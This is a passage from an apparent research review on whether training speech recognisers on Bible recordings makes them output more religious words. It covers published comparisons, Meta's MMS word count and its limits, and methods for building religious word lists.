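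Whether speech is read aloud or spontaneous may matter as much as its topic. *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* includes a small Whisper model fine-tuned on Bible readings by one male narrator. When people described pictures in their own words, this model got about 80% of the words wrong, compared with about 30% for the best model, which was trained on similar recordings. On Common Voice, where volunteers read short sentences aloud, the Bible-trained model got 64% wrong, which was better than every other model tested, including one trained on Common Voice (82%). The Bible-trained model therefore did better on secular sentences read aloud than on spontaneous secular speech.

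The Common Voice result is surprising and may not hold up, since the recordings come from only nine people and the models differ in design and hours of training. The paper's discussion also mentions poor results for the Bible-trained model on financial conversations, but according to the results section, the team did not test that model on them.

### Bible-only training in nine languages

*Faithful Transcription* (Le Ferrand, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of Bible recordings with other training data. It covers five endangered or Indigenous languages (Amis, Tsou and Rukai from Taiwan, Bribri from Costa Rica, and Quechua) and four widely spoken ones with few resources (Swahili, Bambara, Fongbe and Iban). Each language had a New Testament recording of 18 to 44 hours and at least one other collection, ranging from 40 minutes to 11 hours. All the models started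 from the same multilingual wav2vec 2.0 encoder, XLSR-53, and used CTC.

The table gives word error rates on one non-Bible collection per language. "Same source" means the training and test recordings came from the same collection.

| Test speech | Same source | Another non-Bible source | Bible only | Same source and Bible, mixed | Bible first, then same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amis, spontaneous stories | 20.0% | 40.7% | 56.5% | 34.8% | 19.8% |
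| Tsou, spontaneous stories | 31.9% | 65.9% | 63.6% | 44.6% | 28.0% |
| Rukai, spontaneous stories | 53.0% | 78.5% | 81.1% | 67.8% | 49.9% |
| Bambara, traditional storytellers | 41.4% | 60.8% | 72.3% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| Swahili, read speech and web news | 24.1% | 47.1% | 70.1% | 40.4% | 26.7% |
| Quechua, radio conversations | 81.2% | – | 91.5% | 85.1% | 56.6% |
| Fongbe, read speech | 27.0% | – | 60.8% | 51.7% | 19.2% |
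| Iban, radio and television | 19.2% | – | 44.0% | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| Bribri, fieldwork | 88.1% | – | 88.0% | 90.8% | 85.8% |

On held-out Bible readings, the same Bible-only models got between 3% and 18% of the words wrong. On everyday speech, they usually did worse than models trained on a different, much smaller non-Bible collection. Five languages had two non-Bible collections, which allows ten such comparisons, and the Bible-only model did worse in eight. The exceptions were the Tsou stories and a set of Rukai dictionary sentences.

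Mixing the Bible recordings into the other training data raised the error rate in 12 of 14 cases. Continuing the encoder's general training on Bible speech, then fine-tuning on the other collection, did better than leaving the Bible out in 12 of 14 cases, with the largest gain in Quechua.

Le Ferrand and colleagues list several possible reasons for the poor results, including vocabulary, but say they haven't identified the cause. Across their models and test sets, word error rate had a correlation of −0.711 with vocabulary overlap, which is how much of the test recordings' vocabulary also appeared in the training text. This correlation accounts for about half of the variation in error rates. However, collections that share words often also share speakers, microphones and a way of talking, so we can't conclude from the correlation that vocabulary caused the errors.

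They also note that the Bible texts have few distinct words relative to their length. This ratio falls as any text gets longer, so comparing the Bible with smaller collections exaggerates the difference. In some languages, though, the Bible's vocabulary really is narrow. The Iban Bible has 176,208 words and the Iban broadcasts have 59,576, yet the broadcasts contain slightly more distinct words (4,197 against 4,134). In Swahili, where the two texts are closer in length, the ratios are almost the same.

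In five of the nine languages, adding Bible recordings to the first non-Bible collection made the model worse at transcribing *the Bible*, which domain mismatch can't explain. In Iban, the model trained only on broadcasts got 24.9% of the words in scripture wrong, while the model trained on both got 59.1% wrong. Something probably went wrong in the training, such as stopping at a bad point, and this could also account for part of the damage on everyday speech. The result for mixing is therefore weaker evidence than the result for Bible-only training.

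Le Ferrand and colleagues attached a small language model to each recogniser, a table of three-word sequences from the transcripts used in training. The Bible-only recognisers therefore had a text prior built from scripture, in addition to what the network had learned. If any published recognisers over-produce religious words, these are good candidates, but the team reported only word error rates, which don't show which words the recognisers got wrong.

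### More varied training data in Omnilingual ASR

Keren and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a larger scale while developing Omnilingual ASR. They trained CTC models with one billion parameters on different collections, for 100,000 steps each, and compared their character error rates on three sets of recordings. They trained one model only on the MMS New Testament readings. They trained others on those readings and several other collections, but not the collection used in the test, and the last model on all the collections.

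| Test recordings | MMS readings only | Varied data without the test collection | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 35.72% | 20.95% | 11.95% |
| Common Voice | 43.35% | 33.46% | 19.57% |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | 6.34% | 4.30% | 3.27% |

On FLEURS, adding varied data cut the error rate by about 15 percentage points, and adding FLEURS itself cut it by another nine. The varied data brought new topics, but also more hours, more speakers, background noise, telephone calls and spontaneous conversation, so the 15-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of training on scripture. The New Testament readings also stayed in the training data throughout, so the table includes no model trained without them.

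The audiobook row suggests that topic isn't the main problem. The model trained only on scripture got 6.34% of the characters wrong on audiobooks, which are mostly not scripture but do consist of one person reading a book aloud. This comparison is flawed, though, because the audiobooks cover only a few European languages, and the encoder had already been trained on a lot of speech in those languages.

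The mixing proportions also mattered. When Keren and colleagues gave every collection and every language equal weight in training, the error rate on MMS readings was 4.5%, compared with 6.1% under the proportions they eventually chose. But equal weighting raised the error rate from 25.4% to 27.6% on the Babel telephone calls and from 16.4% to 17.7% on Common Voice. Two models trained on the same recordings can therefore differ noticeably, so a tester has to keep the mixing proportions the same too.

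### Bible training compared with none

The Ghanaian health project found that Bible training improved speech recognition. In *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health*, Moore, Asare and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-0.6B, on about 90,000 Bible samples in Ewe, Twi and Dagbani. They then tested it on up to two hours of speech per language about adolescent health, recorded by people in the community. The word error rate fell from 109.3% to 64.8% in Ewe, with smaller drops in Twi (106.6% to 95.1%) and Dagbani (99.1% to 88.1%).

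This doesn't contradict Le Ferrand and colleagues, because the two teams used different comparisons. Moore and colleagues compared Bible training with no further training, which left the recogniser close to useless, with an error rate above 100%. Le Ferrand and colleagues compared it with training on other speech in the same language. Bible recordings can easily improve a recogniser a lot and still leave it much worse than a few hours of people talking would.

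The error rates are also consistent. After Bible training, the error rate for Ewe was 64.8%, which is within the 44% to 92% range that Le Ferrand and colleagues found when they tested Bible-only models on non-Bible speech. Their rate for Fongbe, a close relative of Ewe, was 60.8%. Moore and colleagues had no model trained on health conversations or other secular speech, so they couldn't test whether putting the same effort into different recordings would have helped more. They expect that it would, and recommend collecting tens of hours of health conversations per language.

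All three experiments measure accuracy, not religious leaning, so the Ewe model's lower error rate doesn't show whether any of its remaining mistakes were religious words. Besides measuring error rates, Moore and colleagues asked six native speakers to guess the emotion of a recording from its transcript alone, choosing among 24 labels. The speakers were right 16 times out of 120 with the fine-tuned model's transcripts and eight times with the original model's, compared with five expected by chance. This suggests that the fine-tuned model's transcripts kept slightly more of the meaning, but it doesn't show whether they added anything religious.

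### Isolating the text

Testing whether scripture itself causes any shift requires two models whose training differs only in the text being read aloud. Nobody has published such an experiment on speech recognisers and religious words. The design below combines controls that researchers have used for other purposes.

#### The base model

Both models should start from the same encoder and have the same kind of output layer, because models with different designs can make different kinds of errors. In the Akan benchmark, Whisper transcribed *Nebukadnezar* as the fluent but wrong *Neburankan*, while wav2vec 2.0 broke off partway through the name. If only one of them had been trained on scripture, a tester could easily mistake an effect of the model's design for an effect of the Bible readings.

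The shared encoder's training data also matters. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* points out that XEUS, an encoder covering more than 4,000 languages, was, like MMS, trained on a substantial share of religious recordings. If both models in the comparison inherit the same leaning from this audio, comparing them will not reveal it. XLS-R, an older family of Meta encoders, comes in the same sizes as MMS but was not trained on the MMS readings. Leaving out those readings seems to make little difference to accuracy. When Keren and colleagues fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter versions of both on the same data, each had a character error rate of 10.2% on FLEURS. It is probably better to run the experiment on XLS-R and then repeat it on MMS, although this doubles the computation.

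Neither recogniser should have an added language model in the main comparison. A second round could give each one a word table from its own transcripts, as Le Ferrand and colleagues did, to measure how much the table adds.

#### Readers and recordings

Ideally, the same people would read both texts. LibriVox, a website where volunteers read out-of-copyright books, including the Bible, has enough English recordings for this. *Audio-Based Understanding of Audiobook Narration Appeal* (2026) counted 8,854 English audiobooks there with a single narrator, read by 1,206 people across 65 genres. Different narrators have recorded some of the same books, so a tester can also check how much a change of voice alone affects the results.

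Two datasets make the matching easier. *Libri-Light* (2019) lists the reader, genre and noise level of each file, and *Libriheavy* (2023) supplies the corresponding text for about 50,000 hours of the audio. The tester could pick readers who recorded both scripture and novels, drop recordings with music, and keep the noise levels similar.

Requiring the same readers for both models leaves far fewer usable recordings. Using one reader per model would match most Bible datasets, but the result might depend on that person's voice, so the tester would have to repeat the experiment with other readers. Using many readers produces a more accurate recogniser, but it no longer resembles the Bible-trained systems people use.

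#### Hours, words and vocabulary

The MMS average of 32 hours per language is a sensible total for each model. But the same number of hours can contain different amounts of text. In the Swahili data of Le Ferrand and colleagues, an hour of Bible reading contains about 6,000 words, and an hour of the read speech and web news contains about 9,300. The tester often can't match both hours and words. Matching words seems better because the experiment is about text.

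Vocabulary is harder to match, because scripture is partly defined by its narrow vocabulary. A varied selection of novels would differ from the New Testament in repetitiveness as well as religion. One way around this is to train two secular models, one on many different books and one on a single long, old and repetitive work, such as a translation of Herodotus. If the Herodotus model also writes strange archaic phrases into modern conversations, narrow old texts in general have this effect. If only the scripture model produces an excess of religious words, that would be better evidence that religious content has an effect.

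The secular books will also contain religious language. Nineteenth-century novels often use words like *God*, *heaven* and *prayer*, and Herodotus often mentions gods and oracles. The tester should count such words in the training text before starting. Removing every passage that contains one would distort the novels, but leaving too many in could hide a real effect.

#### Mixing proportions

Two models can differ by accident, so it helps to train several with different amounts of scripture. With a total of 32 hours, the scripture portion could be 0, 8, 16, 24 or 32 hours, with secular reading making up the rest. If religious words in the output rise steadily with the share of scripture, the cause is less likely to be an accidental difference between two particular books. The total has to stay fixed, because otherwise the models with more scripture also have more training data, as happened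 when Le Ferrand and colleagues added Bible recordings to their other data.

The order of training is also worth testing, since developers who follow that advice will train on the Bible first. Fine-tuning on everyday speech afterwards might overwrite any religious wording, or some of it might survive. If the first stage uses only the audio of the Bible readings, the model never sees the text of scripture, so very little religious wording would probably carry over. A tester could check this by comparing a model whose first stage included transcripts with one whose first stage did not.

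#### Repeated training

Training the same recogniser twice gives slightly different results, because the starting values and the order of the clips are partly random. Yong and colleagues therefore trained three models for each condition, with different random speakers where they could. With five English speakers for an hour each, the character error rate was 17.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. With five Mandarin speakers for half an hour each, the rate was 60.3% and the standard deviation 5.8 points. A tester who trained only one Mandarin model per condition could have mistaken random variation for a real difference between conditions.

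Three runs at each of five mixing proportions would mean 15 models. Keren and colleagues report that fine-tuning their smallest recogniser for one language takes an hour on 32 graphics processors, so 15 models would need about 480 processor-hours. A university group could manage that. The second secular text, the second encoder and the two-stage versions would each add runs, and a small team would probably have to choose between them. The number of test recordings needed depends on how rare religious words are.

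#### Ready-made models

An easier option is to compare models that already exist. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) reports tests of two public versions of MMS on newly collected isiXhosa speech. The version fine-tuned on 102 languages from FLEURS got 35.6% of the words wrong, and the version fine-tuned on all the MMS data, including the Bible readings, got 37.2% wrong. Because the two are about equally accurate, a large difference in how often they output religious words would be hard to explain by one model making more mistakes overall. But the second version was also trained on other collections, so the comparison can't show which data caused the difference and is best used as a quick first check.

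### Test recordings that neither model knows

The test speech should be equally unfamiliar to both models. If one was trained on novels and the other on scripture, testing them on a novel would favour the first, which would make fewer mistakes of all kinds. Keren and colleagues gained nine points on FLEURS by training on it, which suggests how large this advantage can be. Meta's own word count has this weakness because Meta compared MMS with a baseline trained on FLEURS.

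Unscripted talk about everyday things, by people whose voices are in neither training set, would suit this purpose. It is also the kind of speech that most users want transcribed. But both models may do so badly on it that few words are recognisable. Adding some secular read speech from a third source, such as news bulletins, would show whether the models differ when the speech is easier. A few held-out chapters of scripture and of the novels are also worth including, to check that each model learned its own material.

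Popular test sets have faults that could distort the comparison. For *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of about 40 languages to check samples from three large collections, including FLEURS and Common Voice. In the version of Common Voice they examined, Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole each had only one speaker, and several languages had repetitive sentences that looked machine-generated.

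Some labels were also misleading. The Cantonese section of FLEURS contained only standard written Chinese, not written Cantonese. Lau and colleagues tested a recogniser for Bokmål, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. It got 23.8% of the words wrong on FLEURS, which is mostly Bokmål, and 49.1% on Common Voice, which is mostly Nynorsk, the other form. Most of the substitution errors were spelling variants. A mission's spelling could cause the same problem, so a native speaker should check which spelling the reference transcripts use before anyone counts errors or religious words.

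### Languages without secular recordings

The matched design works best in languages with many recorded books, which are the languages that need it least. *CSS10* (2019) found LibriVox audiobooks in 95 languages but included only ten, after requiring at least four hours of reading by one person, a matching text and little noise. French is a good second language for the experiment. *LeBenchmark 2.0* (2023) describes more than 6,600 hours of French audiobooks by 130 readers in 15 categories, including religion. About half of the recordings are novels. The recordings have no transcripts and some have background music, so they would need considerable preparation.

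A result from English or French may not apply to smaller languages. Most multilingual encoders were trained on thousands of hours of English, so their output in English depends less on the text prior. Even if scripture had no effect in English, it might still have one in a language the encoder was barely trained on.

For a language whose only long recording is a Bible, the most reliable solution is to commission new speech. Keren and colleagues aimed for ten hours per language from ten speakers, and Le Ferrand and colleagues trained an Amis recogniser on only four hours, with a 20% word error rate on similar speech. The tester would cut the Bible recordings to the same length as the new speech. Commissioning speech and transcripts is expensive and slow, and ten people talking freely still differ from one person reading a Bible. Asking a few speakers to read both a secular text and some Bible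 chapters aloud would remove those differences, if a suitable secular text exists.

A cheaper option is synthetic speech. A tester could train a synthesiser on the Bible recordings, then have the same artificial voice read scripture for one recogniser and news or folk tales for the other. Voice, pace and sound quality would be almost identical. Text variety also seems to matter a lot in this kind of training. In tests on Min Nan, a Chinese language, *Enhancing Low-Resource ASR through Versatile TTS* (2024) found that recognisers trained with synthetic speech were more sensitive to the variety of sentences than of voices.

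Guzmán and colleagues' Bible-trained speech synthesisers were less clear on other texts, so a recogniser trained on their secular speech would learn from worse audio than one trained on their scripture readings. The tester could have native speakers remove garbled clips, then discard enough scripture clips to keep the two training sets the same size.

If there is no secular text to read either, the tester can compare parts of the Bible. Recordings of both Testaments contain long stretches of genealogy, law, travel and court intrigue, and the Hebrew book of Esther never mentions God. The tester could train one model on the chapters with the most religious words and another on those with the fewest, using recordings made by the same reader with the same microphone. Both models would still learn biblical phrasing, so the comparison could detect an excess of words such as *spirit* but not of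 phrases such as "and it came to pass". Even the chapters with the fewest religious words are hardly secular, so a small difference between the models would be hard to interpret.

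## Counting religious words in transcripts

Pratap and colleagues at Meta counted religious words in transcripts from recognisers trained on the MMS Bible readings and from recognisers trained on FLEURS. Their study covers 51 languages and is the closest to a matched comparison so far. It is also the only large direct test of whether training on Bible readings makes a recogniser output more religious words.

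### How Meta's test worked

The team first needed a list of religious words for each language. Without speakers of most of the languages, Pratap and colleagues used an automatic rule based on frequency. They took every word in the New Testament training text and compared its share of that text with its share of the web pages in Common Crawl. A word went on the list if

$$\frac{\text{occurrences in MMS text} \,/\, \text{all words in MMS text}}{\text{occurrences in Common Crawl} \,/\, \text{all words in Common Crawl}} \ge 2.$$

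They add that an automatic rule keeps out the biases of human annotators, such as an annotator's own idea of what sounds religious.

The test covered the 51 languages that had New Testament readings, FLEURS recordings and web text, including English, German, Russian, Yoruba, Shona and Assamese. All 51 use spaces between words. The test did not include Thai or Khmer, which don't use them, although MMS covers both.

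Both sets of recognisers then transcribed the development portion of FLEURS, which developers set aside for checking a model while they build it. For each language, the team divided the number of occurrences of the listed words by the total number of words in the transcripts.

The listed words were much rarer in the MMS transcripts than in the New Testament text. In many languages, they were equally common in transcripts from the MMS and FLEURS-trained recognisers. On average, their share was 0.7 percentage points higher for MMS, which Pratap and colleagues interpret as "a slight bias".

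The English development set has 394 recordings. If each contains about 20 words, the transcripts total about 7,900 words, and 0.7% of that is about 55 words. So in a language with an average gap, MMS would write about 55 more of the listed words than the comparison model over more than an hour of speech.

### Which words made up the difference

For the languages with the largest gaps, Pratap and colleagues asked native speakers to look at the words. They report details for Mongolian and Persian, and also for English.

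| Language | Listed words | MMS compared with the FLEURS-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Mongolian | mostly ordinary words | higher overall |
| Persian | *Jesus*, *spirit* or *ghost* | 4 instances against none |
| Persian | *hand* | 15 times as often |
| English | *jesus* | same rate |
| English | *christ*, *lord* | neither model wrote them |
| English | *men* | 6 instances against 5 |

The Mongolian speaker found that most of the words in question were general language with no particular bias, so one of the largest gaps in the test had little to do with religious vocabulary. Some of the extra words may also be mistakes, because MMS transcribes Mongolian badly. Without an added language model, the version covering 1,107 languages got 55.3% of the words wrong on the FLEURS test recordings in Mongolian, compared with 27.8% in English.

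Persian is the only language where the team reports an excess of religious words. Only two of the words that the rule picked out were religious, and MMS wrote both too often. The excess was four instances, which chance could explain. Those four are also less than a tenth of the Persian gap if the Persian recordings contain about as many words as the English ones, since a gap of at least the average size would then be 55 or more extra words.

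The word for *hand*, *dast*, is harder to interpret. The New Testament mentions hands often, but Persian also uses *dast* in everyday expressions such as *be dast āvardan*, "to obtain". Persian writers sometimes join *be* and *dast* and sometimes separate them. If the New Testament text separates them more often than FLEURS does, MMS would write *dast* as a separate word more often even when it recognized the speech correctly. This is only a guess, but a Persian speaker could check it in an afternoon by reading the relevant sentences.

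The English list includes *you*, *that* and *they*, which are common in the New Testament because it consists largely of stories, speeches and letters. The two models wrote *jesus* equally often, presumably because some FLEURS sentences mention him.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Pratap and colleagues acknowledge that their list has "low precision", meaning that many of the words on it aren't religious. This matters more because they added the counts for all the words together. *You* is so common that a small change in how often a model writes it can outweigh a large change in *jesus*. *Classy words*, a tutorial on formulas for finding the words typical of a category, advises against using simple differences in frequency for this reason.

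Adding the word counts together can also hide extra religious words. If MMS wrote 20 extra religious words in some language but also misspelled *that* 20 times, so that the misspellings didn't match the list, the total would show no difference. The team chose which languages to examine by the size of the total gap, so it would probably have passed over this one.

#### The comparison model

The FLEURS-trained recognisers had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of sentences and recordings as the test used. In the 27 languages for which Pratap and colleagues compared male and female speakers, the average character error rate was 6.5% for models trained on FLEURS and 12.4% for those trained on MMS readings. A recogniser trained on novels or parliamentary debates might also differ from the FLEURS-trained one by 0.7 points. Without such a model, we can't tell how much of the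 0.7-point gap comes from scripture.

In a separate experiment, the team trained recognisers for 18 languages, including English and Persian, on exactly ten hours of MMS readings, and others on ten hours of Common Voice. It tested both on FLEURS, which neither had trained on. The average character error rates were closer together, at 12.2% for the MMS models and 9.3% for the Common Voice models. The team reported only the error rates, but counting religious words in these transcripts would have been a fairer test, though the Common Voice models still had the advantage of more speakers.

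#### The missing reference transcripts

The published chart shows how often the listed words appear in the New Testament text and in each model's output, but not in the reference transcripts. We therefore don't know whether MMS wrote these words too often or the comparison model wrote them too rarely. Suppose, using invented figures, that listed words made up 10% of what people said, 10.2% of the MMS output and 9.5% of the other model's output. The gap between the models would be 0.7 points, but MMS would be closer to what people said. The real percentages would be easy to calculate, since FLEURS includes the reference transcripts.

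Pratap and colleagues also don't say whether they used a language model when they made these transcripts. In their comparison with Whisper, adding one (a table of word sequences from Common Crawl) cut the 1,107-language model's English word error rate from 27.8% to 12.3%. If they also used one for the word count, it may have removed some religious words, and the count is weaker evidence of what the network learned from scripture.

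#### The choice of sentences and languages

Sentences from Wikipedia give a model few opportunities to make religious mistakes. A model can turn *profit* into *prophet* only if a speaker says *profit*, and a sentence about the height of a mountain may contain nothing that sounds like a religious word. Even a model with a strong bias toward religious words would be unlikely to write one there. Conversations about death, illness or family would probably be a harder test.

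The average can also hide large differences between languages. If five languages had a gap of seven points and the other 46 had none, the average would still be 0.7. This is less of a problem here because the chart shows each language separately and the team looked at those with the largest gaps.

A bigger problem is that the test covers only 51 languages, less than 5% of those MMS can transcribe, and all 51 have enough web text for a frequency comparison. It leaves out the smaller languages for which the New Testament is the only substantial recording, and scripture would probably have the most influence in those languages.

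#### What the count supports

Despite these problems, the result is evidence against a strong effect. If training on the New Testament made a CTC recogniser fill its transcripts with scripture, the listed words would have been far more common in the MMS output. The individual checks are more informative than the average because they cover actual religious words. There were four extra instances in Persian and none in English for *jesus*, *christ* and *lord*. MMS therefore seems to over-produce religious words only rarely for read sentences in fairly well-resourced languages.

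The result says little about religious contamination or worldview shift, which a count of single words can't measure.

### From "slight bias" to no bias

Meta's public statements about the test were stronger than those in the paper. In their May 2023 preprint, Pratap and colleagues already reported the 0.7-point result and called it a slight bias. In its technical blog post of 22 May 2023, Meta wrote that the religious content "does not overly bias the model to produce more religious language". In its newsroom post, *Preserving the World’s Language Diversity Through AI* (2023), Meta dropped the word "overly" and wrote that the content "doesn't bias the model" in this way.

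The technical post may also have lacked the word *overly* at first. Engadget's *Meta’s open-source speech AI recognizes over 4,000 spoken languages* quotes the same passage, including the explanation about CTC, with the wording "does not bias the model". Engadget also quotes a sentence about how MMS compares with existing models, and that sentence differs from the current post too. Given two differences, it is more likely that Meta edited the post than that Engadget misquoted it.

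The press mostly repeated Meta's claims. AI Business' *Meta Unveils AI Models that Translate Over 4,000 Languages* quotes the newsroom sentence and attributes it to the researchers, whose paper had reported a slight bias. The Decoder's *Meta's new open source models speak more than 1,100 languages* makes the weaker claim that the model "does not tend to generate overly religious speech". Maginative's *Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech Project Brings AI-powered Speech Technology* repeats Meta's assurance but asks whether relying on a single domain, especially one as loaded as religion, could limit the language the models learn.

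The claim also shifted from religious language to worldviews. Engadget's reporter worried about a model "heavily biased toward Christian worldviews" and offered Meta's statement about religious language as the answer, but a word count can't settle a question about worldviews. Pratap and colleagues do the same in their paper, where they respond to the worldview risk by citing their word count as evidence of "only little bias".

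In the 2024 journal version, Pratap and colleagues added a paragraph on potential biases, acknowledging that the data comes from a "narrow and biased domain" and that transcripts could lean towards religion. They did not change the test or its result.

### Choosing words by frequency

A better word list could improve the count considerably. Frequency is still a sensible way to find candidates, because nobody can read every word in 51 languages. But the selection rule should ignore differences that rest on a few occurrences and distinguish words that are slightly more common in scripture from those that are much more common.

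One widely used alternative is the log-odds ratio with a prior. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, presented it as a way to find the words that distinguish political groups, using speeches from the US Senate. For a word $w$ that occurs $y_B$ times in a Bible text of $n_B$ words and $y_W$ times in a web text of $n_W$ words, the formula is

$$\delta_w = \log \frac{y_B + \alpha_w}{n_B + \alpha_0 - y_B - \alpha_w} - \log \frac{y_W + \alpha_w}{n_W + \alpha_0 - y_W - \alpha_w}.$$

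Each fraction is the odds that a randomly chosen word is $w$. The prior adds $\alpha_w$ imaginary occurrences of the word to both texts, according to how common it is in some background text, and $\alpha_0$ is the total number of imaginary words. This pulls the two estimates together, especially for a rare word. (This prior is a statistical device and has nothing to do with a recogniser's text prior.)

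The next step is to ask how reliable the difference is. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), which used the method to compare male and female streamers, gives the approximate variance:

$$\sigma^2(\delta_w) \approx \frac{1}{y_B + \alpha_w} + \frac{1}{y_W + \alpha_w}.$$

Dividing $\delta_w$ by $\sigma$ gives a z-score. A value above about 2 means that random variation alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

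#### A worked example

Suppose a New Testament text has 180,000 words and a sample of web text has 1,800,000 (both counts are invented). The background text is the two combined, with its word counts divided by 100, so $\alpha_0$ is 19,800.

| Word | Bible count | Web count | Frequency ratio | Log-odds difference | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *jesus* | 900 | 90 | 100 | 4.42 | 42.0 |
| *spirit* | 360 | 180 | 20 | 2.89 | 32.0 |
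| *sandals* | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.6 |
| *you* | 3,600 | 14,400 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 47.7 |

Meta's rule would put all four words on the list, because every ratio is at least 2. *Sandals* qualifies on the strength of two occurrences. For this word, $\alpha_w$ is 0.07, so

$$\delta = \log \frac{2.07}{199{,}797.93} - \log \frac{5.07}{1{,}819{,}794.93} \approx 1.31, \qquad \sigma \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{2.07} + \frac{1}{5.07}} \approx 0.82.$$

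The z-score is 1.6, so a tester who required at least 2 would leave *sandals* out.

But the z-score is highest for *you*, not *jesus*. It measures how confident we can be that a difference exists, and with thousands of occurrences we can be very confident that even a modest difference exists. Ranking words by z-score, as many studies do, would therefore make the problem with Meta's list worse. The tester should also require a large difference, for example a $\delta$ of at least 2, which means the odds of the word appearing are at least about seven times as high in scripture. Only *jesus* and *spirit* pass both tests. However, a stricter threshold may drop words such as *father*, which has a religious use but is also common elsewhere.

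Other formulas have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Modelling Creativity* (2016) used the log-likelihood ratio to find words associated with creativity, and kept only those scoring at least 10.83, which corresponds to a significance level of 0.001. In the example above, *sandals* would score about 2 and *you* about 2,000. Requiring a minimum number of occurrences also removes noise. *A Systematic Media Frame Analysis of 1.5 Million New York Times Articles* (2020) ignored words that appeared fewer than 100 times, but in a text as short as the New Testament, that cutoff would also exclude many biblical names.

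#### Clustered words and second baselines

Some biblical words occur many times in a few places, so a total count can make them seem more widespread than they are. In the King James Version, *begat* appears dozens of times in the first chapter of Matthew, which lists the ancestors of Jesus. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) avoids this problem by counting how many documents contain a word rather than how often it occurs. A tester could treat each of the New Testament's 260 chapters as a document, so *begat* would count only once for Matthew 1.

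A second baseline would help filter out words such as *you* that aren't specifically religious. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026), a study of AI agents, calculates each word's z-score on two benchmarks and ranks words by the lower score. A tester could do the same with web text and novels as the baselines. *You* stands out against web pages, but its z-score against novels should be much lower because novels also contain dialogue, while *Jesus* should stand out against both.

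The web baseline may itself contain scripture. Hutchinson cites an audit of MADLAD-400, a text collection drawn from Common Crawl. The auditors found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of the 498 languages in a preliminary version. If more than half of a language's web text came from the Bible, even a word found only in scripture would have a frequency ratio below 2, and Meta's rule would exclude it. With 40% Bible text, the rule would still exclude a word five times as common in scripture as in the remaining pages, because its ratio would be 1.9. This is unlikely to have affected large languages such as English much, but it could ruin the list for a small one. Removing pages that match known Bible verses before counting would largely solve the problem.

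### Sorting the candidates

Native speakers should sort the candidate words that the formula produces. Meta consulted speakers after the count, and only for languages with large gaps. Asking them before the count would be better, because the results couldn't influence their judgement. Two speakers could sort the words independently and a third could settle disagreements, which would reduce the annotator bias that Pratap and colleagues wanted to avoid. Ideally, at least one would not be Christian, because a word that sounds ordinary to a churchgoer may sound distinctly Christian to someone else.

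Several short lists would be more useful than one long one. In the Akan benchmark, recognisers had trouble with archaic terms, formal constructions and biblical names, but only the names are clearly religious.

| List | English examples | Likely meaning of an excess |
|---|---|---|
| Biblical names | *jesus*, *galilee*, *pharisees* | Religious vocabulary, unless people in the recordings have the same names |
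| Religious terms with other uses | *lord*, *spirit*, *temple* | Possibly religious, depending on the sentence |
| Archaic or formal words | *behold*, *verily*, *unto* | The style of an old translation |
| Words that are merely frequent | *you*, *that*, *they*, *men* | Narrative style or general recognition errors |

The last list works as a control. If a Bible-trained model writes *jesus* and *they* too often by the same proportion, there is no particular reason to suspect a religious leaning, but an increase in the names alone would be a reason to suspect one. The tester should report the counts for each list separately, along with the individual words behind any large difference.

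Names and titles need different treatment across languages. In an experiment on New Testament verses, *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* separates names that translators carry over by sound, such as *Jesus*, *Peter* and *Galilee*, from titles that they translate, such as *God*, *Lord* and *the Holy Spirit*, to check whether speech encoders match sentences merely because the names sound alike. The distinction is also useful for word lists, because a tester can often recognise a carried-over name without knowing the language. However, these names can also appear in non-religious speech, since *Jordan* is also a country, *Mary* and *Paul* are common names, and many Spanish-speaking men are called *Jesús*.

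#### Finding religious terms through aligned verses

For translated titles, verse numbers can do much of the work. Suppose *spirit* occurs in 300 of the roughly 7,950 verses of an English New Testament, and a tester wants the equivalent in a language that nobody on the team speaks. A program can check which words of the other translation appear mainly in the same 300 verses. In this invented example, one of the candidates is the right word and the other means "and":

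| Candidate | Share of the 300 *spirit* verses | Share of the other 7,650 verses |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 270 (90%) | 60 (0.8%) |
| Second word | 280 (93%) | 6,000 (78%) |

The second word appears in slightly more of the *spirit* verses, but it is also common in other verses, so the first is the better match. The tester could use one carefully chosen English list to produce comparable lists for every language with a New Testament. The tester could then also compare results between languages, which Meta's lists don't really allow because each contains different concepts.

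The method works less well when translators use a phrase instead of a single word. The traditional Protestant term for God in Vietnamese is *Đức Chúa Trời*. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so a program would treat this as three words. *Trời* on its own means "sky", and listing it would make the program count weather reports as religious language. The program should count the whole phrase instead. A native speaker also needs to check each word's other uses, since verse alignment only shows how it is used in scripture. For example, *Èṣù* would enter a Yoruba list as the word for the devil, although it is also the name of a deity.

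### Inflected forms and misspellings

In many languages, a religious word takes many different forms. Finnish has *jumala* ("god"), *jumalan* ("of god"), *jumalaa* and *jumalalle*, among others. If a program treats each form as a separate word, some may be too rare to be included in the list, and the tester will miss them in the transcripts.

The usual solution is to reduce every word to its base form before counting. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025) did this with standard English software before comparing how nineteenth-century newspapers in the northern and southern United States used words related to *slave* and *servant*. Most smaller languages have no such software. Grouping words by their first few letters would work reasonably well for Finnish but not for Swahili, where *nabii* ("prophet") becomes *manabii* in the plural. In such languages, a speaker may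 have to list the forms of the 50 or so most important words.

The list and the transcripts must also use the same spelling conventions. Pratap and colleagues converted their training text to lower case and removed punctuation, so their models' transcripts don't distinguish *Lord* from *lord*, or the evangelist *Mark* from the common noun *mark*. If the program compares exact spellings, it will miss every word that is capitalized in the tester's list.

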